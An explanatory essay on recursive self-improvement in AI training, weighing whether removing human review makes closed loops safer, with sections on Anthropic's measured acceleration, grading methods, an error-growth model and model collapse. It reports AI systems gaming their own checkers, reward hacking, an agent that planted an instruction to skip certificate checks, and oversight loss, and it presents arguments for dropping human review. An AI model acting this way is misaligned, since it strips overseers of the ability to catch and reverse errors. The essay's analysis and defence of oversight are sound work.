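# Human oversight in closed-loop AI training: does removing it make recursive self-improvement safer, or only compound errors?

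## What is a closed training loop, and what do people do in one?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, long before any machine could attempt one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, parts of the process are now routine engineering. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, reason and operate software) now produce some of their own training data and grade some of their own answers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, language models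 also write most of the code.

A training loop is closed when the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. For the most part, people still check the results. Some researchers see these reviewers as a bottleneck, and others think they keep the process on course. Judging between the two views requires some knowledge of what the reviewers do, which is easiest to see by following one turn of the loop.

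### One turn of the loop

Take a model in training to get better at mathematics, one that writes, solves and grades its own problems.

Someone first has to choose the goal, such as whether the model should improve at mathematics, and whether that means contest puzzles with short answers or thirty-page proofs. People still make this choice almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues treat it as the bottleneck that keeps humans involved, and they divide it into two problems. The first is checking whether a line of research paid off, which better measurement could make easier. The second is deciding what is worth measuring, which no checker can settle.

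People used to write the training problems, or gather them from textbooks and competitions with the answers attached. In self-play, the model proposes a problem and then tries to solve it, and some versions start without any human-written examples. The model might propose, for instance, counting the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are multiples of 7 but not of 11.

The model then generates answers, usually several, whereas in an older style of training people wrote worked solutions for it to imitate. In this example it makes eight attempts. Five give 130, which is correct because the range contains 142 multiples of 7, and the 12 that are also multiples of 11 must be excluded. The other three give 142 because they don't exclude them.

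Someone or something must now grade the eight attempts. A mathematician could mark them, or a ten-line program could count the numbers. Either would provide an external signal, meaning information from outside the model. An easier alternative is an intrinsic signal, a grade that comes from the model itself, such as the agreement among its answers. Here 130 wins the majority vote, so the five attempts that gave it score 1 and the other three score 0. Chen and colleagues keep the word "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks formal proofs. They would call a majority vote a "judge", their term for a checker without that guarantee.

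A common update method starts by subtracting the average score, here 5/8, from each attempt's score. The attempts that gave 130 get +0.375 and those that gave 142 get −0.625. The training software then shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the first kind of attempt more likely and the second kind less likely. If five attempts had made the slip and three had avoided it, the figures would be the same with the answers swapped, and the software would push the model towards 142 just as hard. The update step has no way to distinguish the two cases. People provide the software and settings and monitor the run, though AI now does much of the programming.

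After training, the developer tests the new version on problems outside its training data and compares it with the old one. People design these tests and read samples of the output, though AI models increasingly grade it. Someone then decides whether to release the new version. For a self-improving system, public release is a rather late checkpoint, because the next round depends on the version the developer uses in-house. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic is now speeding up its research with models it has not released.

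Definitions differ on how much of this has to change before the improvement counts as recursive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of four stages: diagnose a limitation, propose a revision, evaluate it, and implement it. It calls the process recursive when the system applies those stages to its own method of improving, even if a person still approves the changes. News reports often reserve the term for systems that need no human involvement. Chen and colleagues draw a distinction that matters more for safety. They use the term bounded self-refinement for cases such as a mathematics model that improves against a fixed answer-checker. If the model also rewrites the checker, no fixed outside standard remains, and its score may rise only because the checker has become more lenient.

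### Who checks each change

Chen and colleagues sort systems into three levels by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change before it takes effect. In our example, a mathematician reads every problem and solution before it enters the training set. With a human on the loop, checking is automatic, but people audit the results and decide what to release. The ten-line program marks the answers, and a researcher reviews a sample and approves the new version. In a closed loop, the model writes the problems, votes on the answers, updates itself and swaps in the new version, all without human review.

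Nearly all the work in the survey falls in the middle, with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and rarest among systems that do AI research themselves. Chen and colleagues consider closed loops most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better". Their picture of the field is uncertain because a single annotator corrected the classification and because the survey covers the leading companies' practice only where they publish it. The most advanced loops are therefore the most likely to be missing from the survey.

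How much people are involved can also differ from step to step. A laboratory may use majority voting to grade millions of answers that no one reads, and still have a committee decide whether to release the model. The phrase "removing the human" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the step.

It also matters whether the person was only verifying or also overseeing. Verification is checking, by human or other means, whether an output or a change is correct. Human oversight is people's power to inspect, correct, redirect and stop the process, and it includes verification. The counting program verifies that the answer is 130, probably more reliably than a tired mathematician would. It cannot decide that the model has had enough number puzzles, or halt the run because the model has found a way to edit the marking script. A developer could automate all of the verification and keep all of the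 oversight, or employ a hundred people to mark answers without giving any of them the authority to stop anything.

### Two kinds of error, and two ways to be safer

In this debate, "error" can mean a wrong answer, or it can mean a wrong goal or an unsafe habit. A model can pick up the second kind of error while its answers stay correct or even improve.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the second kind. In the system, Hyperagents, one agent edits its own editing procedure and a second agent that performs tasks. Researchers planted test tasks involving websites with self-signed certificates, which fail the check programs normally use to confirm they have reached the genuine site. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, and continued to do so after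 further rounds on a clean set of tests. All of these versions could pass a test of whether their code did its job.

"Safer" also has two meanings. A loop may be safer because it produces fewer errors, of either kind, or because people can still notice and reverse the errors it produces. If an automatic checker replaced the mathematicians and made half as many mistakes, but left no record that anyone could follow, the loop would be safer in the first sense and less safe in the second. Which sense matters more depends on how bad the remaining mistakes are. A wrong count of multiples of 7 is easy to correct later, but an inherited instruction to ignore security checks may not be, particularly if the versions that carry it are already helping to build the next ones.

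### How far automation has gone

Most of the public evidence about a working loop concerns Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, Anthropic wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself*, because Claude wrote much of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company added that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. By the third quarter the multiple had reached 45 for the average engineer, and in September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. (An average and a "typical" engineer may not be the same thing, so the jump from 8 to 45 is hard to read.)

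Code is only one input to research, so several times more code does not mean several times more research. Kwa (2026), who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, used standard economic models to estimate that the eightfold increase in code more than doubles what a researcher produces. His calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that colleagues disagree with him.

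METR has since measured the result more directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews, according to the list reprinted in the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

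METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence. The main statistic METR could publish is narrower and uses an index that combines many tests. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8).

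Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of method change the 1.9 estimate to anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how the philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by a different method. One recent model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and a run of that size usually brings a one-off jump that is easy to mistake for a steeper trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR's conclusion rests mainly on evidence the public has not seen. That may well be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to settle the point. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The speed-up may look too large because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's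 progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has at times understated gains in practical use.

METR attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, a pace of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed a lot in late 2025.

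AI mostly assists people, and METR saw only early signs of research that runs without them. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", which leaves a person to supply the ideas and judge the results. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, under supervision. In an informal poll reported by The Indian Express, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such polls are weak evidence, but if the answers are even roughly right, most of that individual gain doesn't carry through to the finished model, possibly because AI has not yet sped up other parts of the work.

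Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

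In a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. It based this on what it expects from future models. In August the company had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold; the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Two days after the November filing, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) had found no separate announcement or fuller analysis. It also compared the risk warnings in successive versions of the filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after the fact, and in November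 it added that this had already happened. The filing also warns that the company may lose track of some of its own processes, to a degree that makes them hard for any group of people to understand and control.

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic had slowed the development of new models by the end of November, with a six-week lag to run until January and a review to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision, so the slowdown was an act of oversight that didn't depend on a check failing first.

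## What are the arguments for removing people, and for keeping them?

The most common argument for a closed loop is that people slow it down. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a forecast by Anthropic: if Claude writes code faster than staff can review it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Anthropic was not recommending that anyone drop the review, but its forecast supplies most of an argument for doing so:

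1. AI can carry out most steps of a research cycle much faster than people can.
2. A cycle cannot finish before its slowest required step.
3. Human review is a required step, and it is becoming the slowest.
4. So a developer that drops human review will improve its models faster.

Recursive Superintelligence aims to automate the whole cycle. When it announced its plans in May 2026, it had $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). On its homepage, the company calls AI that recursively improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence". Its leader, Richard Socher, told Brandom (2026) in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* that the system would come up with research ideas, implement them and validate the results, all automatically. The company also promises to prioritise safety.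 In January, Socher spoke of closing the loop "in a correct way", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), but much depends on what "correct" means.

### What review costs

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, one of which people spend on review. If AI makes the other nine days' work 100 times faster, that work takes about two hours and the whole cycle takes 1.09 days. The cycle is then about nine times faster than before, and review takes up 92% of it. Even if the other work took no time, a one-day review would limit the gain to a factor of ten. Without the review, the cycle would take 0.09 days, 111 times faster than the original.

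Human review does slow the loop, and it takes up a larger share of each cycle as the other steps get faster. But the calculation leaves out any errors the reviewers catch. It shows that the loop would run faster without people, but gives no reason to think it would be safer.

People could also review only some of the changes. If they check a tenth of them, review takes 0.1 days and the cycle is 53 times faster than the original. Review may not be the only slow step, either. Suppose a training run takes another full day that AI can't shorten. The cycle is then 4.8 times faster with full review and 9.3 times faster without it, so removing people only about doubles the speed. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects this kind of friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He argues that AI agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers get many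 ideas to work together.

The early results in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) fit that description. One task was to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on a single processor. The score was in bits per byte, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had reached 0.9372, after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from their solution. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers intended.) Recursive's system reached 0.9109. In a race to train another small model to a set standard, it cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Recursive chose these tasks because they have clear measures and because it could harden the scoring against reward hacks, so people had settled what counted as better before the loop started.

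Speed matters more to a developer with rivals. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, considers self-improving AI inevitable. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, concludes from this that people who care about safety should be among those building it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a simple game to examine what each of two developers should do if the other might go ahead. Starting a self-improving process brings 1 unit of benefit to the developer that starts it and does r units of damage to both. What follows depends on r, and on whether two processes do twice the damage of one:

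- With r at 3/4 and damage that adds up, each developer gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. If both start, both end up at −1/2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- With r at 3/2 and damage that adds up, starting costs a developer more than it brings in, so neither should start.
- With r at 3/2 and a single shared catastrophe that a second process makes no worse, a developer whose rival has started loses 3/2 by abstaining and only 1/2 by joining in. If neither has started, neither has a reason to.

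"They will do it anyway" is a good reason to start only in the last case, and only if the rival does go ahead. An agreement to hold off would also be stable in that case, because neither side would gain by breaking it. Starting doesn't reduce the danger in any of the three cases.

### Human judgment as a weak signal

Another argument for removal concerns the quality of human grades:

1. Human graders disagree with one another, and the same person may grade differently on another day.
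2. A model that trains on their approval can learn to look right instead of being right.
3. An automatic grader can apply one standard to every answer.
4. So automatic grades are a better basis for training.

*Constitutional AI* is the best-known early attempt to act on something like this. Developers at the time usually made a chatbot less harmful by paying people to compare pairs of its answers, then training it towards the answers they preferred. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced the human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution". The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it. Bai's team then trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced the human ones. The team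 wanted to supervise more output than people could read, and to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels.

Crowdworkers found the model trained with AI grades less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested the general method, by then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), on tasks that included writing summaries. Human judges liked the results about as much as those from training on human preferences.

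People were still involved, though. They wrote the principles, supplied the helpfulness labels in Bai's experiment, and judged the finished models in both. They now expressed their judgment through a page of text and a final test instead of thousands of separate labels.

The argument is weak where it assumes that applying one standard makes grading better. A grader that makes the same mistake every time is consistent, but its mistakes add up, whereas the scattered mistakes of many people partly cancel out. Still, the complaint about people is fair. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that emphasizes the risks of losing oversight, acknowledges that human overseers make mistakes and can be manipulated.

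### Human judgment as a ceiling

The most ambitious argument for taking people out of the grading comes from two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert looks at a proposed action and grades it before anyone has tried it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

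1. A grade of this kind records what the expert expects to happen, and the real outcome may differ.
2. Training on such grades favours the strategies that experts already appreciate.
3. Some of the best strategies are ones that experts undervalue.
4. So a system that depends on these grades cannot get far beyond the people who give them.

Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A teaching assistant could learn from exam results, or a materials scientist's assistant from measurements of strength. Their best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

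Silver and Sutton's case is persuasive where real-world outcomes or a proof checker can clearly show whether a result is good. It applies less well to review after the fact, because people can often recognise a good result that they could never have produced, as a mathematician does when following someone else's proof. Silver and Sutton allow for this by counting a person's report that a cake they ate was tasty as a grounded reward, since the person is describing a consequence.

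They also keep people in charge of the goal. In their example, a user asks for something broad, such as getting fitter, and the system builds its reward from signals like heart rate and sleep. It then corrects the reward over time based on how satisfied the user is, so a little human feedback guides a lot of automatic learning. They want to take most of the verification away from people but leave people some of the oversight.

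Silver and Sutton accept that agents of this kind would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. They also expect three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes and detect when it is causing distress. Second, a badly chosen reward can be corrected in response to people's concern before it does great damage. Third, physical experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement. The first benefit depends partly, and the second almost wholly, on people whose concern the system detects and acts on, so a loop without them would lose much of what makes the proposal reassuring.

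Human correction may fail even with people present. A system rewarded for reducing signs of human concern can fix the problem or hide it, and hiding it may be easier. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that Silver and Sutton's plan leaves open how to give such an agent acceptable goals.

Recursive's founders also worry about human limits. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, co-founder Tim Rocktäschel borrows novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", beyond which knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it. If he is right, human review will eventually be too shallow as well as too slow. But even if people are likely to lose track of the process, it doesn't follow that we should let that happen.

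### The claim that removal is safer

None of these is an argument that removing people makes a loop safer. Clune comes closest to making one, because he thinks self-improving methods can make AI development safer. He cites work that he and his colleagues have done in which one AI searches for another's weaknesses. In Rainbow Teaming, for example, one model keeps trying to make a second model produce something harmful, using many kinds of attack, and the developers then train the second model to resist them. Socher told Brandom that the two could go back and forth for millions of iterations, making the target "safer and safer".

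This is a good argument for automatic testing, because a human team could not try millions of attacks. But a developer can run them all automatically and still have a person decide what counts as harmful, read a sample of the failures and approve the new version. Neither Clune nor Socher claims that removing that person would improve safety.

Nobody appears to have defended that stronger claim at length. What follows is a reconstruction of what a defender would need to show:

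1. The best automatic check lets fewer serious errors through than a human reviewer does.
2. Adding a human reviewer to that check makes the combined result worse.
3. The check stays sound as the system changes, and it covers goals and habits as well as answers.
4. Nobody will need to stop or redirect the process for a reason that the check misses.
5. So the loop is safer with no people in it.

Even if an automatic check catches more bad changes than a person does, that alone doesn't justify removing the person, because the two together may catch more than the check alone. Suppose the check misses 10% of bad changes and the person misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated and both must approve each change, only 2% of bad changes get through, a fifth of what the check alone would let through. A person who can only block changes can't let through anything the check would have stopped.

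A reviewer can still make things worse. A manager with a deadline might overrule a correct warning, or engineers might build a weaker check because they assume someone will read the output anyway. A slow reviewer could hold up an urgent security fix. These failures are plausible, but each has a narrower remedy than removing people. For example, the developer could take away reviewers' power to overrule warnings but leave their power to block.

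The other premises are even harder to establish. Some might argue that the check is sound because a capable system would guard its own goals against change, but whether it would has to be tested by experiment. Even if every premise held, the loop would be safer only in that it produced fewer errors, and people would have given up the means of reversing those that remained.

Even firm supporters of AI-assisted research can oppose removing human oversight. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee speaking only for himself, complains that fear of recursive self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect. But it also calls letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight a bad idea, and supports laws to prevent it.

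### Collaboration instead of autonomy

Two researchers at Meta reject the idea that safety and speed pull in opposite directions. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should build AI to do research with people:

1. AI cannot yet run all of its own research well, and its goals may differ from those of the people it affects.
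2. People and AI are good at different parts of research, so together they will find important new methods sooner.
3. People who take part in every step can steer the work and learn from it.
4. So "co-improvement" is both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

Weston and Foerster want developers to treat collaboration as a skill to measure and train. Benchmarks would test how well a model helps researchers choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures, and developers would create training data to improve it. Coding ability improved a great deal once developers targeted it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same for collaboration.

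Their claim about speed seems to clash with the ten-day example, where removing a reviewer made the cycle twelve times shorter. Both can be true if running experiments is less of a limit than knowing which to run, because faster cycles save no time when they go in the wrong direction. Weston and Foerster point to past breakthroughs that researchers reached after many wrong turns, such as the pairing of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the neural network AlexNet.

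This position paper, however, contains no experiment that compares a mixed team with an autonomous system. The argument for speed may also stop holding over time. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and as it does, people will contribute less to finding new methods. The argument for steering would still hold, because it doesn't depend on people being better researchers.

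Weston and Foerster criticise Silver and Sutton for leaving little room for cooperation with people, and quote their admission that people would have fewer chances to intervene. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because Silver and Sutton's design includes user feedback. The two camps are also less separate than their papers' titles suggest. Foerster and Clune both helped develop The AI Scientist, one of the end-to-end automated research systems that Weston and Foerster contrast with their own approach.

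Steering matters most when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better", the case that Chen and colleagues single out. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares such a system to a line of descent whose later generations could be quite different from their ancestors. Each generation might be an improvement by the standard of the one before it, and the last might still be something that nobody at the start would have wanted.

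Some fixed point outside the system would prevent this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a safety limit must lie beyond what the program can rewrite, or the program could remove it. It concludes that people and institutions are the natural place for the limit, and at present the only one, and recommends a human veto over self-modification. The formal argument supports placing the limit outside the program more strongly than it supports giving it to humans, since a fixed test on a locked server is also beyond the program's reach. But someone still has to keep the server locked and replace the test when it becomes out of date.

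### Errors that feed back

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, offers a more general argument for keeping people. Engineers call a system closed-loop if it measures the results of its actions and adjusts to them, whether or not a person also reviews the adjustments. An open-loop system carries out its plan regardless. The argument for people goes like this:

1. An open-loop system cannot improve itself, because the results of its actions never reach it.
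2. Somebody else therefore has to improve it, and can ask each time whether the change is a good one.
3. A system that improves itself from feedback need not give anybody that opportunity.
4. So restricting such systems, or requiring a person in their training, lowers the risk.

An engineer might answer that feedback usually keeps a machine steady, as when a thermostat stops a heater from overheating a house. Factories have used feedback controllers for decades, and their designers keep them safe by limiting how far and how fast a controller can change anything. The danger therefore depends on what the system measures and whether it can change the target or the limits. Restricting all feedback would give up a lot of useful technology for a modest gain in safety.

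A small model shows why correction matters so much in a loop that builds on its own output. Let e be the amount of error in one generation of a system:

$$e_{t+1} = a(1-c)\,e_t + b$$

Here c is the share of existing error that a checker corrects. The carry-over factor, a, is how much of the uncorrected error reaches the next generation. If a is above 1, those errors grow as the next generation builds on them. The last term, b, is the new error each generation adds.

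If a = 1.1, b = 1 and error starts at zero, then without correction error reaches about 16 after ten generations and keeps growing. If a checker corrects 30% each generation, error levels off near 4.3. Correction must exceed about 9% for error to level off at all, and correcting 10% still lets error climb to 100. If a were 0.7, error would settle at 3.3 without a checker. Anyone who claims that unchecked loops must run away is assuming that errors grow as they pass from one generation to the next.

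The model requires a corrector if a is above 1, but the corrector doesn't have to be human. With an automatic checker that corrected half of all errors, error would settle at 2.2, lower than with a person who corrected 30%. This supports automation if the checker catches every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that one new error in ten is of a kind the checker never detects, perhaps because it shares the mistake with the AI model it is checking, and that it still corrects half of the rest.

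| Generation | No correction | 30% of every kind | 50% of most kinds, none of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 57.3 | 4.3 | 7.7 |

For twelve generations, the automatic checker in the last column does better than the checker that corrects 30% of errors of every kind. From the thirteenth it does worse, because the errors it misses have kept growing. A developer who compared the two over ten generations would pick the wrong one. The numbers are invented, and the model measures wrong answers and wrong goals on a single scale, which isn't possible with real errors. But it shows that a checker's average score can matter less than whether it misses the same errors as the system. People miss errors too, and the case for keeping them is stronger if they miss different ones.

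The model also holds c constant, which favours every kind of checker. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes "oversight loss", in which a system's abilities grow faster than its supervisors' power to detect, limit or reverse harmful behaviour. If this happened, c would fall from one generation to the next, and once it dropped below 9%, error that had seemed stable would start growing again.

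### Whether the people who stay can still judge

That possibility troubles those who want to keep people in the loop as much as those who don't. Conitzer thinks people need to be in the loop to judge well, because leading models have recently failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw. For the same reason, he considers fully automated alignment research (research into giving AI acceptable goals) a contradiction in terms. Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right before seeing what happened next.

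Yet he doubts that people could keep up if the process accelerated sharply. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, reviewers will find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's assurance that its successor is safe. This is a problem for both the speed argument and the argument for keeping people, because a reviewer who approves everything in a few seconds adds almost no delay and corrects almost nothing.

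Some developers are already moving towards less human involvement without having settled the argument. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. On his published scale of AI adoption, he put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions.

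Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding meaningless, and they propose audits to test for understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. If nobody on the team could, work on that piece would stop until somebody could. Because the auditors would only sample the work, this would take less time than reading everything.

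*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for robots. Constant monitoring limits how many robots can learn at once, but unsupervised robots have no reliable response to an unfamiliar failure. The paper suggests reserving human attention for moments such as an irreversible movement, a conflict between two measures of success, or a proposed change to a safety component. It also warns against measuring autonomy by how rarely people take the controls, because takeovers may become less frequent while people spend more time labelling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining the checkers.

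## Does training on unchecked output make a model worse?

Researchers have studied how errors carry over from one model to the next most closely in the simplest loop, where each model trains on the previous model's unchecked output. They call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse." Most proposals for self-improvement grade the output in some way, so this loop is harsher than most real ones. But it shows how useful a model's output is as training data when no information comes in from outside.

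### The simplest case

The smallest useful "model" is a bell curve, or normal distribution, which has two settings: a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Suppose some real data, such as people's heights, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The first generation sees n samples and fits its own curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make those samples most probable:

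$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m)^2$$

The second generation fits a new curve to n samples from the first generation's curve, without using any real heights. The third generation receives n samples from that new curve.

On average each fit makes the curve slightly too narrow. The fitted mean m sits at the centre of the samples it came from, so the samples lie closer to m than to the true mean. An identity gives the size of the effect:

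$$\sum(x_i-\mu)^2=\sum(x_i-m)^2+n(m-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the squared error of a mean of n samples averages σ²/n. That leaves (n−1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1−1/n)σ². The next generation loses the same fraction of what remains, so after t generations

$$E[s_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma^2$$

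With n = 100 samples per generation, each generation loses 1% of the remaining variance on average. About 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. With 10,000 samples per generation, the loss over 100 generations would be only 1%.

The mean also drifts, because each fit misses the previous mean slightly and nothing corrects the error. The variances of these errors add up to σ². The curve therefore ends as a spike about as far from the true mean as a randomly chosen real height typically is.

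Dividing by n−1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ², but the variance in a typical run still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99%. With 100 samples, a typical run is down to about 36% after 100 generations, while a few runs with inflated variance keep the average at σ². *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) both prove that with this corrected formula the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Maximum likelihood, which divides by n, adds bias to this random shrinkage, and the typical run keeps only about 13%. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024)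 likewise finds that bias in the estimate makes the decline worse.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose the data are words instead of heights, and each generation copies the frequencies it finds in 100 samples. A word that makes up 1% of the real data has a 37% chance of not appearing in those samples. For a word that makes up 10%, the chance is about 0.003%. The common word can become less frequent in one generation and more frequent again in the next. But once the rare word is missing from the samples, the model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations.

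Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model converges on output that barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety. In their version of the word example, the process always ends with one word repeated forever, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original frequency.

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives the rate of loss. With N samples per generation, the expected probability that two random draws differ is multiplied by (1−1/N) each generation, the same factor as for the bell curve. Population geneticists use an almost identical formula for small, isolated populations, which lose rare gene variants by chance alone.

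Real neural networks give some probability to cases missing from their training data instead of simply copying frequencies, so a lost case can come back and cases that never existed can appear. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: a finite sample, a model too simple to represent the data, and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit. A network has all three, while the bell curve and the word example have only the first. Because these errors can offset or reinforce one another, the formula can't predict how fast a language model would decline.

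Early collapse is also easy to miss if a developer watches only the average test score, because a case that comes up once in a thousand examples hardly affects that average.

### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues looked for the effect in OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta that is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the tuned model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, or word fragments, and had it generate a continuation for each block. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained the next generation on it. They continued this process up to generation 9 and repeated each experiment five times.

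The measure was perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. When generations after the first trained on no original data, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The model scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the degraded versions had learned much of the task.

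The samples look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but recognisable paragraph about architecture. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text that the first model would have been very likely to write, and also some that it would almost never have written. The researchers penalised repetition to test whether it was to blame, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

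Part of this decline may come from the models' use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random and so favours common phrasing from the start. The experiment also fine-tuned an existing model each time, whereas *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) trained language models from scratch in a similar loop. Those models also lost variety and eventually collapsed to a single point, according to the summary in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*.

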